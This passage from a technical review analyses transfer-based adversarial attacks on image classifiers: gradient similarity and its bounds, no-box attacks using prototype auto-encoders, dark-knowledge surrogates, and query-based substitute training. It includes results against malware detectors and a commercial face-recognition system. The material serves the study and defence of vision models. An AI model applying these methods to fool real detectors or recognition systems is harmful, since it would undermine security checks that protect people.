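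They tested the account without querying the victims. Using MNIST digits 8 and 9, they trained victims on 5,900 images and substitutes on 5,900 other images with their correct labels, attacked 1,000 test digits, and repeated the experiment ten times. The substitutes included three kinds of linear classifier (support vector machines (SVMs), logistic and ridge), as well as SVMs with a nonlinear kernel and small neural networks. They trained each kind with weak or no regularization and again with stronger regularization, which penalizes large weights. The table gives the average error rate of twelve victims, in per cent, for changes of length 2, about the same as changing every pixel by 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1.

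| Kind of substitute | Weak or no regularization | Stronger regularization |
|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 22 | 69 |
| Logistic | 31 | 51 |
| Ridge | 21 | 43 |
| Nonlinear SVM | 57 | 68 |
| Neural network | 56 | 66 |

Stronger regularization improved every kind of substitute. The linear SVMs also show that high label agreement does not ensure transfer. A weakly regularized SVM misclassified about 3% of ordinary test digits, so two such models agreed on at least about 94% of them. Attacks of length 2 against one of these models always succeeded when computed on the victim itself, but only 27% succeeded when computed on a substitute with the same design and settings but different training digits. When computed on a strongly regularized SVM, 80% succeeded. The two substitutes' gradient similarities to the victim were 0.14 and 0.32, respectively.

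Regularization may have helped by shrinking the part of a model's weights that no other model shares. Suppose an SVM's weights consist of a part that all training samples would produce and a part peculiar to its own sample. In many dimensions, the peculiar parts of two models are nearly at right angles, so the similarity between two models trained in the same way equals the common part's share of the squared length of the weights. This share was 0.14 for weakly regularized SVMs and 0.88 for strongly regularized ones. If the common parts point the same way, a weakly regularized and a strongly regularized SVM should have a similarity of √(0.14 × 0.88), or 0.35. The measured values were 0.35 and 0.32, depending on which of the two was the substitute. The same calculation works about as well for the logistic and ridge classifiers.

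Demontis and colleagues put more stress on the shape of the loss. An irregular loss has many local peaks close to the starting image, and the attack may climb a peak that the victim's loss lacks. This is plausible for neural networks, but it can't explain why linear models gained the most from regularization, since their input gradient is the same everywhere and they have no local peaks. The variance measure that Demontis and colleagues use covers both explanations, because resampling the data can move a network's peaks or change the direction of a linear model's weights.

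An easily fooled substitute is therefore not a good sign for the attacker. In one example, a change of length 0.45 was enough to fool a weakly regularized SVM, while a strongly regularized one required a change of length 1.7. Weak regularization does make a victim more vulnerable. With changes of length 1, white-box attacks fooled weakly regularized linear SVMs on 96% of digits and strongly regularized ones on 19%. This difference comes from the size of the victim's gradient, which the attacker can't influence.

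A second experiment used Android apps. The attacker added up to 30 features to each malicious app to make a malware detector accept it. Across pairs of models, gradient similarity had a correlation of 0.91 with the similarity between the changes computed on the substitute and those computed on the victim. A high correlation is almost guaranteed here, because the attack computes the changes from the gradients. Gradient similarity also had a correlation of 0.69 with the ratio of transfer error to white-box error when the attacker could add five features. This result is more informative, and it means that gradient similarity accounts for about half of the variation in the ratio. The pairs come from only ten kinds of model, so they provide less independent evidence than their number suggests.

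All of these tasks have two classes, and the largest network had two hidden layers of 200 units, so the results may not hold for large image classifiers. Later theory does point in a similar direction. *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack* analyses attacks computed on several substitutes at once and recommends simplifying substitutes that overfit, meaning that they fit peculiarities of their training data.

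### A lower bound on transfer

The linear approximation ignores how the gradient changes along the way. Yang and colleagues included this by assuming that both models are β-smooth: when the input moves by a distance r, the gradient of the loss changes by at most βr. A small β means a smooth model. For untargeted attacks of length at most ε, they proved that

$$\Pr(\text{transfer}) \ge (1-\alpha) - (\eta_S+\eta_V) - \frac{\varepsilon(1+\alpha)-c_S(1-\alpha)}{\varepsilon-c_V} - \frac{\varepsilon(1-\alpha)}{\varepsilon-c_V}\sqrt{2-2s_{\min}}$$

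Transfer here means that both models classify the original image correctly and the altered one wrongly. The attack fools the substitute with probability at least 1 − α, and η_S and η_V are the two models' error rates on ordinary images. Their sum appears because an image that either model already gets wrong doesn't count. The lowest gradient similarity at any input, for any label, is s_min. The remaining two quantities are

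$$c_S = \min_{(x,y)} \frac{\min_{y'\ne y}\ell_S(x+\delta,y') - \ell_S(x,y) - \beta\varepsilon^2/2}{\|\nabla_x\ell_S(x,y)\|}$$

$$c_V = \max_{(x,y)} \frac{\min_{y'\ne y}\ell_V(x+\delta,y') - \ell_V(x,y) + \beta\varepsilon^2/2}{\|\nabla_x\ell_V(x,y)\|}$$

Both c_S and c_V are distances along a gradient. A perturbation that fools the substitute must move the input at least c_S along the substitute's gradient. Any perturbation that moves the input more than c_V along the victim's gradient will fool the victim. The term βε²/2 is the largest possible error of the linear approximation, so it makes c_S smaller and c_V larger.

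The proof uses the fact that the tips of two unit vectors with cosine similarity s are √(2 − 2s) apart. A perturbation of length ε therefore moves at most ε√(2 − 2s) less along the victim's gradient than along the substitute's. Markov's inequality, which turns an average into a limit on a probability, then limits how often the distance along the victim's gradient falls short of c_V. The square root is 0 when the gradients coincide, 0.77 at the similarity of 0.71 from the two-number example, 1 at a similarity of 0.5, and 1.41 when the gradients are at right angles.

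The last term usually reduces the bound sharply because s_min is the lowest similarity over every possible input, including random noise. Two models can be well aligned on real photographs and still have an s_min near zero or below. If the attack always fools the substitute and c_V isn't negative, the bound can't exceed 1 − √(2 − 2s_min), which is zero when s_min is 0.5. Even the average similarity between the digit networks of Demontis and colleagues was only 0.65 to 0.80, and the minimum must be lower.

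The bound also guarantees nothing when the substitute is an exact copy of the victim, even though every adversarial example then transfers. Yang and colleagues summarize the bound (in its targeted form, which has the same structure) as C − k√(1 − s_min), with C and k positive. For an exact copy, s_min is 1 and the last term is zero. But c_S is then the minimum over images, and c_V the maximum, of nearly the same quantity, and the smoothness terms push the two further apart. Since c_S is no larger than c_V, the third term is at least 1 when the attack always succeeds on the substitute. C is therefore zero or negative, and so is the bound. The theorem is useful as a guide to what to measure, but it can't predict a success rate.

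Later researchers mostly measure these quantities at real images. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2023) replaced β with the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the input. This eigenvalue measures how sharply the gradient changes at a given image. The paper also defined an average similarity over the data, which an experimenter with access to both models can estimate from a sample of images. Its restated theorem still uses the lowest similarity, but only over the data distribution.

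### Why smoothness matters as well as direction

Making the models smoother (lowering β) raises the lower bound on transfer, because it raises c_S and lowers c_V. But it also lowers the upper bound that Yang and colleagues proved. Together, the bounds tie transfer more closely to gradient similarity when the models are smooth. They don't imply that smoothness increases transfer regardless of similarity.

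Yang and colleagues were trying to reduce transfer. They wanted to defend an ensemble, a group of classifiers that make a joint prediction, by making its members fail on different adversarial examples. Their training penalized gradient similarity between members. It also penalized large gradients near each image, as a practical way to enforce smoothness.

On CIFAR-10, an ensemble trained for dissimilar gradients without the smoothness penalty kept 56.1% accuracy under one-step FGSM with ε = 0.02, compared with 44.2% for the ensemble trained with both penalties. Under 50 steps of BIM with ε = 0.01, the ensemble without the smoothness penalty had 0.0% accuracy, while the other had 50.6%. Apparently, dissimilar gradients at the original images hindered the first step of the attack, but later steps reached points where the members shared vulnerabilities.

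These were white-box attacks on the whole ensemble, and the smoothness penalty also makes each member harder to fool, so the comparison doesn't isolate transfer. However, Yang and colleagues also measured transfer between members directly. They found that adversarial examples still transferred between members trained with GAL, an earlier ensemble method that penalizes gradient similarity without enforcing smoothness. Yang and colleagues explain that two boundaries can run very close together yet be at right angles almost everywhere if at least one keeps changing direction.

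*Training Robust Ensembles Requires Rethinking Lipschitz Continuity* examines the Lipschitz constant, which limits how much a model's output can change for a given change in its input. Lowering this constant made a single model more robust but increased transfer between the members of an ensemble. This result doesn't contradict the upper bound, because the Lipschitz constant limits the size of the gradient, while β limits how fast the gradient changes. The result also agrees with the finding of Demontis and colleagues that strongly regularized models resist attacks better as victims and produce more transferable attacks as substitutes.

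### Matching the gradients directly

An attacker who wants similar gradients could train for them. Sobolev training, a general technique for fitting a function's derivatives along with its values, would add a penalty to the soft-label loss:

$$L = L_{\text{soft}} + \frac{\mu}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big\|\nabla_x S_k(x_i)-\nabla_x V_k(x_i)\big\|^2$$

where μ sets the weight of the penalty. The attacker can compute the substitute's gradients exactly but has to estimate the victim's from queries. Without queries the penalty is unusable, and Zhang and colleagues call similarity difficult to optimize directly because it depends on an unknown victim.

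With soft labels, the attacker can estimate the gradient one input value at a time, as in the attack that Xu and colleagues describe. Raising and lowering each value takes 6,144 queries for a 32×32 colour image. The attacker can reduce this to 3,073 by only raising each value and comparing the results with a single query of the unaltered image (a forward difference). The same queries give the gradients for all the classes, since each response includes the probability of every class. Even so, the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 would require about 154 million queries, and the 30 million that Kariyappa and colleagues allowed for MAZE would cover fewer than 10,000 images.

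Random directions require fewer queries per image. On average, the squared difference between the two models' slopes along a random direction is 1/3,072 of the squared difference between their full gradients. Training on enough random directions would therefore also bring the full gradients together, with one extra query for each direction. But each query provides very little information about the gradient. An estimate from ten random directions has a cosine of only about 0.06 with the true gradient.

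The attacker can also test the substitute's gradient by moving an image a short way along it and querying the result. The victim's loss increases by approximately the step length times the size of the victim's gradient times the similarity between the two gradients. One extra query therefore measures how well the substitute's direction works at that image. Methods that query the substitute's own adversarial examples collect this kind of information, which may help explain why the imitation game transferred so well. A small increase in loss shows that the direction is wrong, but the attacker still has to find a better one.

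Hard labels make direct matching much harder because they change only at the boundary. The attacker first has to find a point on the boundary, and can then take small random steps from it and note which side each one lands on. By a rough calculation, if the boundary is flat nearby, about 4,800 steps on a small colour image would give an estimate of the boundary's direction that has a cosine of 0.71 with the true direction. The estimate is for that one point, which may be some distance from the image the attacker wants to alter.

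Even perfect gradient matches at the queried images would leave the models free to differ elsewhere. If the substitute is β_S-smooth and the victim is β_V-smooth, then at an image x′ a distance r from a queried image x,

$$\|\nabla\ell_S(x')-\nabla\ell_V(x')\| \le \|\nabla\ell_S(x)-\nabla\ell_V(x)\| + (\beta_S+\beta_V)\,r$$

The attacker can reduce r by querying near the images to be attacked and β_S by training a smoother substitute, but cannot control the victim's β_V.

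## Training targets that carry more than a class label (from 2020)

Matching the victim's gradients and having the victim label better-chosen images both require queries. An attacker can also change what the substitute learns to predict. Since 2020, researchers have replaced the class label with a whole image or with another network's probabilities for every class. Most of these methods need no queries.

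### Twenty images and no queries

Li, Guo and Chen (2020), in *Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks against DNNs*, studied an attacker who cannot query the victim and has neither a large training set nor a model pretrained on one. The attacker has at most 20 labelled images from two classes, including the image to attack. Earlier researchers had named this the no-box setting but had not developed a practical attack for it.

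The substitute in this setting approximates the victim's task rather than the victim itself. It separates only two classes, while the victims in the main experiment distinguish 1,000, so the attack works only if the features the substitute learns from a few images also affect the victim's predictions.

Cross-entropy training does badly here because the 20 labels contain only 20 bits of information, and a network with millions of weights can reproduce them from almost any difference between the images, including their backgrounds. Once the network gives every training image the right class with high confidence, the loss is close to zero and further training changes the network little. Li and colleagues' classifiers fitted the training images quickly, but on new images from the same two classes, where guessing would give 50% accuracy, the VGG networks averaged 68.49% and the ResNets 63.65%.

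These classifiers already used weight decay (a penalty on large weights), dropout (switching off random parts of the network during training) and augmentation (adding altered copies of the images). Regularization had greatly helped Demontis and colleagues' substitutes, but those had 5,900 training images. With only 20 images, even a simple, stable fit may depend on an accidental difference between the classes. Augmentation has a similar limit, because cropping or flipping a picture doesn't add a new animal or background.

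### Pictures as targets

Li and colleagues replaced the classifier with an auto-encoder, which consists of two networks. The encoder converts an image into an internal code, and the decoder converts the code back into an image. The simplest version learns to reproduce its input:

$$L_{\text{plain}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big\|\mathrm{Dec}(\mathrm{Enc}(x_i))-x_i\big\|^2$$

Each image now supplies a target for every colour value, so the network overfits less. But the network can reproduce a picture without being able to tell a cat from a dog.

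Two other versions alter the input and keep the original picture as the target. In one, the encoder receives the picture rotated by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, and in the other it receives the picture cut into four shuffled tiles. To restore the picture, the network has to learn something about its content, such as where an animal's legs belong. Neither version uses class labels.

The most successful version does use them. Li and colleagues choose one image from each class at random as its prototype, x⁽⁰⁾ or x⁽¹⁾, and train the auto-encoder to output that prototype for every image of the class:

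$$L_{\text{proto}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big((1-y_i)\big\|\mathrm{Dec}(\mathrm{Enc}(x_i))-x^{(0)}\big\|^2 + y_i\big\|\mathrm{Dec}(\mathrm{Enc}(x_i))-x^{(1)}\big\|^2\Big)$$

The label yᵢ is 0 or 1, so only one of the two terms counts for each image. With ten cat images and ten dog images, the network learns to turn every cat image into one particular cat image and every dog image into one particular dog image. A larger version has 20 decoders that share an encoder, and each decoder has its own pair of prototypes.

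With a single decoder, the target is always one of two pictures, so it contains no more information about an individual image than the label does. The benefit must come from how the task shapes the network. Drawing a whole picture is harder than producing one confident score, and the training loss was still falling when Li and colleagues stopped training. The 20-decoder networks averaged 73.12% accuracy on new images when used as classifiers, with each image assigned to the class whose prototypes were closer to the outputs.

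### Attacking an auto-encoder

An auto-encoder has no class probabilities for an attack to lower, so Li and colleagues construct one from distances:

$$L_{\text{adv}} = -\log\frac{\exp\!\big(-\lambda\|\mathrm{Dec}(\mathrm{Enc}(x))-\tilde{x}\|^2\big)}{\sum_j \exp\!\big(-\lambda\|\mathrm{Dec}(\mathrm{Enc}(x))-\tilde{x}_j\|^2\big)}$$

x̃ is the prototype of the image's own class, and the sum covers this prototype and those from the other class. The scaling factor λ is 1. If the output is at a squared distance of 1 from its own prototype and 3 from the other, the loss is 0.13. If the attack reverses these distances, the loss rises to 2.13. The versions without prototypes replace x̃ with the original image and the other class's prototypes with images from that class.

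The attack raises this loss with 200 steps of BIM and then runs 100 steps of the Intermediate Level Attack (ILA). ILA searches for a perturbation that pushes the encoder's output further in the direction that BIM moved it.

The attack loss contributes little, and most of the effect evidently comes from the features the encoder has learned. When Li and colleagues skipped BIM and used an image from the other class to set the direction for ILA, the victims' average accuracy was 32.47%, compared with 31.26% for the full procedure.

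### Results on photographs and faces

The main test used eight victims and 5,000 photographs from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. The table gives the victims' accuracy in per cent, so lower figures mean a better attack. The last row is for a ResNet-50 trained on the same 1.2 million images as the victims.

| Substitute | Inception v3, ε = 0.1 | ResNet-152, ε = 0.1 | All eight, ε = 0.1 | All eight, ε = 0.08 |
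|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 86.64 | 88.72 | 87.55 | 87.55 |
| Ordinary classifier, 20 images | 80.86 | 83.76 | 81.29 | 81.64 |
| Plain reconstruction | 63.94 | 60.64 | 57.78 | 65.13 |
| Shuffled tiles | 50.28 | 46.24 | 46.04 | 54.41 |
| Rotation | 48.14 | 47.40 | 45.35 | 53.43 |
| Prototype, one decoder | 36.46 | 37.92 | 33.94 | 45.73 |
| Prototype, 20 decoders | 33.68 | 34.72 | 31.26 | 43.11 |
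| ResNet-50, 1.2 million images | 51.12 | 30.30 | 36.26 | 39.24 |

Adversarial examples made on the ordinary classifier barely affect the victims, while those made on a substitute trained only for reconstruction, which ignores the labels, lower the victims' accuracy by about 30 points. The gap between classifiers and auto-encoders also appears with another attack on internal features, so ILA doesn't explain it. Under that attack, the victims kept 77.39% accuracy on examples from the ordinary classifier and 28.82% on examples from the prototype substitute.

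The comparison with the ResNet-50 is less clear. At ε = 0.1, the 20-decoder substitute does better against seven of the eight victims, all but ResNet-152, which has a similar design to the ResNet-50. At ε = 0.08, it does better against only two. With this smaller budget, the victims regain 12 points of accuracy against the prototype substitute but only 3 against the ResNet-50, so the prototype perturbations depend more on their size. Li and colleagues describe running BIM for 300 steps on the ResNet-50 without ILA, which probably favoured their own method.

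For face verification, where a model decides whether two photographs show the same person, each substitute trained on ten pictures of two people. Li and colleagues plotted correct matches against false matches. Against FaceNet, one of the two victims, the prototype substitute with five decoders did best, beating even a model trained on a large collection of faces. Rotation was the best method without labels. The shuffled-tile substitutes failed to learn, partly because shuffling destroys the structure of a face.

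They also tested a commercial celebrity-recognition system. The prototype attack reduced its accuracy from 100% to 15.40% at ε = 0.1 and to 33.67% at ε = 0.08. An attack using a substitute trained on millions of faces reduced it to 14.29% and 21.85%, respectively. Here too, the prototype attack weakened more at the smaller ε.

### A drawn pattern does better

These budgets are about three times the common 8/255, and at that size an attacker may not need a substitute. In *Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks with Training-free Hybrid Image Transformation*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) drew concentric circles, tiled them across the image, and kept only the pattern's fine detail. They then blurred the original image, added the pattern, and clipped the result to the budget. At ε = 0.1, the attack fooled ten victims 98.13% of the time on average, compared with the 68.74% they report for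 the 20-decoder prototype substitute.

The prototype figure of 68.74% is 100 minus the victims' accuracy, so it includes photographs that the victims would have misclassified without an attack. Excluding those errors lowers it to about 64%. The circle test's figure includes no such errors, because all ten victims had classified its photographs correctly. The circle test also included two victims that Li and colleagues had not used, but its average on the eight shared victims is still 97.8%.

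The circles beat the prototype substitute without using any gradient, so success at this budget is weak evidence that a substitute has learned gradients like the victim's. The direction of the change still matters, since perturbations of the same size from the ordinary classifier did almost nothing. But Li and colleagues noticed moiré-like patterns in their altered images, and the two attacks may partly exploit the same sensitivity to repeated fine detail.

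### Learning without labels from more data

Restoring rotated or shuffled pictures is a form of self-supervised learning, in which the targets come from the data. Another form is contrastive learning, in which the network learns to give similar internal features to two altered versions of the same input and dissimilar features to different inputs.

*Hard No-Box Adversarial Attack on Skeleton-Based Human Action Recognition with Skeleton-Motion-Informed Gradient* (2023) trained a substitute this way on recordings of human movement, without queries or labels. With no labels, the attack has no class boundaries to cross, so it uses the features of dissimilar recordings as a guide. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a review with its own benchmark, describes an image method called AGS that builds adversarial examples into contrastive training of the substitute.

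Some evidence suggests that networks trained on large unlabeled datasets make good sources of adversarial examples. *Exploring Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Vision Transformers trained with DINO* (2022) compared vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, with a ResNet-50. Adversarial examples usually transfer poorly between these two designs. They transferred better in both directions when the transformers were trained with DINO, a self-supervised method, than when they were trained on labels.

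*Boosting Generative Adversarial Transferability with Self-supervised Vision Transformer Features* (2025) took this further with dSVA, which trains a generator to disrupt the features of two self-supervised transformers, one trained with DINO and the other trained to fill in hidden parts of images. In the 2026 benchmark, dSVA had an average success rate of 58.52% across 13 victims and defences, compared with 75.07% for LTP, an older generator that disrupts the features of an ordinary classifier. dSVA did slightly better than LTP against a standard vision transformer (56.3% to 53.5%) and much better against a defence that cleans images with a diffusion model (46.9% to 26.0%). These results don't suggest that self-supervised features are better in general, though the two generators also differ in other ways.

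### Soft targets from a teacher

An attacker with plenty of data can get soft labels without querying the victim by taking them from another network trained for the same task. Training a student network on the probabilities from this teacher network is called knowledge distillation, and was originally a way to compress large networks. The information in the probabilities of the wrong classes is called dark knowledge.

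These probabilities indicate how close the teacher's boundaries are. If the teacher T has logits z_a and z_b for two classes, then

$$\log\frac{T_a(x)}{T_b(x)} = z_a(x)-z_b(x)$$

and the boundary between the two classes lies where this gap is zero. To a first approximation, its distance from the image is the gap divided by the length of the gap's gradient. Suppose the teacher gives a picture of a papillon (a small dog) a probability of 0.9 for papillon, 0.09 for chihuahua and 0.0001 for goldfish. The gap is 2.3 for chihuahua and 9.1 for goldfish, so unless the gradients differ greatly, the chihuahua boundary is much nearer. The hard label shows only that both gaps are positive.

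The probabilities at several images constrain the gradient, though those at one image don't give it. In the earlier example with two input values, suppose the score is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and the probabilities reveal its value exactly. The points (1, 1) and (1, −1) then give w₁ + w₂ and w₁ − w₂, which determine both weights. Hard labels at the same points would leave a range of gradient directions possible.

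In this setting, however, all of that information concerns the teacher, not the victim. *Model Mimic Attack* is an exception because it uses the victim as the teacher, which is the soft-label matching described at the start. With a separate teacher, the attacker could compute the attack on the teacher directly, and a student that copied the teacher perfectly would transfer no better. Any gain must therefore come from differences between the student and the teacher.

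### What the dark-knowledge experiments measured

Yang, Xiao and Yu (2022), in *Boosting the Adversarial Transferability of Surrogate Models with Dark Knowledge*, found that training a surrogate on soft labels improved transfer. They argued that a hard label describes an image badly, because a picture of one breed of dog also contains features of other breeds and perhaps a pillow or a car. Their "dark surrogate" minimizes the soft-label loss, using a teacher's probabilities instead of the victim's.

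On CIFAR-10, soft labels alone changed FGSM success by only −1.8 to +3.1 points across six pairs of substitute and victim. The teacher was so confident about its own training images that its probabilities were nearly hard labels. Yang, Xiao and Yu then used CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one training picture into another, and had the teacher label the results. Training on these less clear-cut pictures raised success by 17.7 to 27.0 points over the ordinary substitutes.

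Another of their experiments separates the effect of the labels from that of the pictures. CutMix normally assigns labels by area, so a picture made of 70% dog photo and 30% car photo gets probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, even if the pasted rectangle shows only sky. On ImageNet with ε = 16/255, adversarial examples made on an ordinary ResNet-18 fooled nine victims 60.4% of the time on average. Training with CutMix and area labels lowered this to 52.0%, while CutMix with the teacher's labels raised it to 78.3%. Softening the labels is therefore not enough, because the pattern of the wrong-class probabilities also matters. Later tests also found lower transfer with uniform label smoothing, which gives all the wrong classes the same small probability.

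The teacher can have a different design from the student. The table gives average success rates (%) over the nine victims, all with the same strong attack.

| Substitute | No teacher | ResNet-18 teacher | DenseNet-121 teacher | MobileNet-v2 teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 60.4 | 78.3 | 71.9 | 81.6 |
| DenseNet-121 | 60.0 | 90.2 | 79.6 | 87.6 |
| MobileNet-v2 | 50.9 | 72.2 | 59.6 | 60.8 |

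Every teacher improves every substitute. DenseNet-121, by far the deepest of the three networks, is the worst teacher for all of them, including a DenseNet-121 student. Yang, Xiao and Yu do not settle what makes a good teacher. The gains also depend on the attack. With one-step FGSM, substitutes whose teacher had the same architecture gained only about 2 to 10 points.

On faces, soft labels helped even without CutMix. In attacks that make the ArcFace model accept one person as another, they raised the success rate from 60.6% to 69.9%, and adding CutMix raised it to 76.8%.

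### Later tests of soft targets

The effect also holds for targeted attacks and newer designs. *RaPA* (2025) introduced an attack that randomly removes some of the substitute's weights at each step, and tested it with a ResNet-50 substitute against five transformers and CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and texts. On average, the victims predicted the chosen wrong class 45.0% of the time with an ordinary ResNet-50 and 58.3% with a dark surrogate. Without weight removal, the dark surrogate reached only 20.6%, so the attack mattered more than the training target.

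It is less clear how soft the targets should be, and whether to mix in hard labels. Yang, Xiao and Yu found that success rose steadily as they reduced the share of hard labels to zero. Pradhan, Shiwakoti and Bathuri (2025), in *Teach Me to Trick*, report that a 30% share of hard labels mostly helped, but their figures are mixed. Without extra softening of the teacher's output, PGD success changed by +1, 0, −2 and −2 points in four comparisons.

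Pradhan and colleagues also varied the temperature, a number that divides the teacher's logits before the softmax. A temperature of 5 softens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.39, 0.34 and 0.27. Raising the temperature from 1 to 5 lowered PGD success by 1 to 10 points in all eight comparisons, although the students' accuracy hardly changed. They suggest that too much softening hides the teacher's boundaries.

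Pradhan and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10 with a single victim (GoogLeNet) and large perturbations, typically changing each colour value by about 25 of its 255 steps. PGD attacks on the best student, a ResNet-18 that alternated between two teachers, fooled the victim 95% of the time, compared with 93% for attacks on the better teacher and 96% for attacks on both teachers together. They did not train a ResNet-18 without a teacher, so the students' success may owe as much to the network design as to the soft targets.

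## Matching the decision boundary and the relations between classes (from 2021)

An attacker who can query the victim doesn't need a separate teacher, but how much each answer helps train the substitute depends on the image queried and on how the loss uses the answer. Starting in 2021, several groups extended output matching to compare the substitute and the victim near their decision boundaries or along paths from one class to another. Some extensions require extra queries, while others only change how much weight the loss gives each answer.

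### Querying the substitute's adversarial examples

Wang, Yin and colleagues (2021), in *Delving into Data*, train a substitute on generated pictures, as DaST does. For each generated picture x, they run an attack such as PGD on the current substitute to find a perturbation δ. They then send both x and x + δ to the victim and train the substitute to match both answers:

$$L_S = \|V(x)-S(x)\| + \|V(x+\delta)-S(x+\delta)\|$$

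They call this adversarial substitute training. The perturbed picture lies just across one of the substitute's boundaries. If the victim also changes its prediction, that supports the substitute's boundary. If the victim keeps its original prediction, the substitute's boundary is too close to the picture in that direction, and training pushes it outwards. Either way, the query tests a direction that an attack would use. This method perturbs the picture with a standard attack, whereas the imitation game of Zhou and colleagues collected similar evidence with real pictures and a trained generator.

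The table gives success rates in per cent for PGD with a budget of 8/255 against a VGG-16 victim on CIFAR-10. Every substitute is a VGG-13 trained on the victim's probabilities.

| Training pictures | Untargeted | Targeted |
|---|---|---|
| The victim's own training images | 23.15 | 10.35 |
| ImageNet photographs | 22.94 | 10.28 |
| Jacobian augmentation | 30.19 | 15.38 |
| DaST | 32.45 | 16.28 |
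| *Delving into Data* | 42.31 | 29.89 |

The victim's own training images produced one of the two worst substitutes for attacking it, although they should be the best material for learning the task. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the limited number and variety of real images. The victim's probabilities for these images may also have been nearly hard labels, as they were for Yang, Xiao and Yu's teacher. Nearly hard labels help the substitute classify ordinary images but reveal little about where the victim's decision boundaries lie.

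A substitute trained on good images can transfer well. In *Inter-Class Topology Alignment for Efficient Black-Box Substitute Attacks*, Meng, Shao and colleagues (2024) trained a substitute on the full CIFAR-100 training set, using plain squared error to compare its outputs with the victim's. PGD examples from it fooled a ResNet-50 victim 96.38% of the time. Wang and colleagues report 18.33% with the same training images and victim architecture, so their low figures must be due in good part to how they trained the substitute.

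Their own ablation, which adds the parts of the method one at a time, also shows a modest gain from the adversarial examples. On CIFAR-100, a basic generator led to 8.27% untargeted success. Three changes that made its pictures more varied raised this to 31.27%, and the adversarial examples then raised it to 35.48%. On MNIST, they added 3.5 points. The adversarial examples need extra queries, and the ablation has no version that uses those queries for more generated pictures instead.

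The method from *Delving into Data* lost its lead over DaST when the substitute network changed. *DST* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up with the same first author, repeated the comparison with a ResNet-34 as the substitute. Against VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, DaST reached 56.25% and the method from *Delving into Data* 53.91%. Against ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, the latter's earlier lead of 13 points became a deficit of less than one point. In these tests, the choice of substitute network evidently mattered more than the choice of training method.

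### Giving some answers more weight

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Efficient Data Free Black-box Adversarial Attack*, also want the substitute to learn the victim's boundary, but they do it by weighting the generated pictures. Their loss has three terms:

$$L_S = L_{\text{dis}} + \beta_1 L_{\text{bd}} + \beta_2 L_{\text{adv}}$$

$$L_{\text{dis}} = d\big(V(x),S(x)\big)$$

$$L_{\text{bd}} = d\big(V(x),S(x)\big)\cdot \mathbf{1}\{v(x)\neq s(x)\}$$

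$$L_{\text{adv}} = d\big(V(x),S(x)\big)\cdot \mathbf{1}\{v(\tilde{x})=s(\tilde{x})\}$$

Here d is a distance between outputs, v and s are the classes that the victim and the substitute predict, and x̃ is a PGD example made from x. The indicator **1** is 1 when the condition in braces is true and 0 otherwise. With probabilities, d is the length of the difference between the outputs, and with hard labels it can be the cross-entropy. Both β₁ and β₂ are 1 by default.

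The boundary support loss, L_bd, uses only pictures that the substitute and the victim classify differently. Such a picture lies between the two models' boundaries, so correcting the substitute there should bring its boundary closer to the victim's. The adversarial support loss, L_adv, uses pictures whose adversarial example both models put in the same class. Zhang and colleagues reason that the two boundaries are already close near such a picture, and that giving it extra weight in the loss keeps the substitute moving in the right direction.

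All three terms contain the same distance, measured at the unaltered picture x. The indicators have no useful gradient, so they act only as weights that count each picture once, twice or three times. If the victim labels a picture a cat and the substitute labels it a dog, but both label its adversarial example a frog, the picture counts three times. If the models agree on a picture but its adversarial example fools only the substitute, the picture counts once.

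This is nearly the opposite of adversarial substitute training, where the substitute learns most from attacks that fail to transfer. Here, a failed transfer lowers the picture's weight, and the attacker queries the victim on x̃ but never uses the answer as a training target. The second indicator is also 1 when PGD fails to change either model's prediction, which is weak evidence that the boundaries are close.

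The method also introduces a generator that doesn't compete with the substitute. It learns to make images that the substitute assigns to randomly chosen classes, and an entropy term rewards it for covering all the classes evenly. In each epoch, the method starts with a new generator, saves the images it makes, and then trains the substitute on them.

With 250,000 queries on CIFAR-10, untargeted PGD succeeded 99.02% of the time, compared with 40.69% for *Data-Free Model Extraction*. The ablation suggests that the two added losses account for little of this 58-point gap. The table gives success rates in per cent.

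| Version | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 77.13 | 99.26 | 94.36 |
| Without boundary support | 73.69 | 96.02 | 91.58 |
| Without adversarial support | 74.06 | 97.34 | 90.12 |
| Without the entropy term | 72.45 | 93.78 | 90.16 |

Removing either support loss lowers the result by about 2 to 4 points, even on SVHN, where the full method is far from 100%. No version removes both. If their effects add up, the two losses together contribute about 5 points on CIFAR-10, but the total could be larger because each may partly make up for the other's absence. Most of the gap must come from the new generator and the rest of the training procedure.

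The procedure mainly saves queries. With 60,000 of them, Zhang and colleagues reached 98.0% success on CIFAR-10 and a substitute accuracy of 61.9%. *Data-Free Model Extraction* eventually reached 97.8% success with an accuracy of only 43.9%, but needed far more queries. (The text says 400 million, while the graph ends at 4 million.)

### Comparing the victim's answers with one another

The losses above compare the two models one picture at a time. Dynamic Substitute Training, the method in *DST*, also compares the distances between the outputs for different pictures. It treats a batch of B pictures as a graph whose nodes are the model's outputs and whose edges are the distances between them. With A for the table of distances, the loss is

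$$L = \alpha_1\sum_{j=1}^{B} D_{KL}\big(V(x_j)\,\|\,S(x_j)\big) + \alpha_2\,\mathrm{MSE}\big(A^V,A^S\big), \qquad A^V_{jk} = \|V(x_j)-V(x_k)\|$$

where MSE is the mean squared error and A^S contains the same distances for the substitute. The substitute trains to lower this loss, and the generator trains to raise it.

Suppose the victim outputs the probabilities (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) for one picture and (0.2, 0.7, 0.1) for another. The Euclidean distance between these outputs is 0.57. An overconfident substitute that outputs (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) predicts the right class for both pictures, but its outputs are 0.99 apart. The second term penalizes the difference between these two distances.

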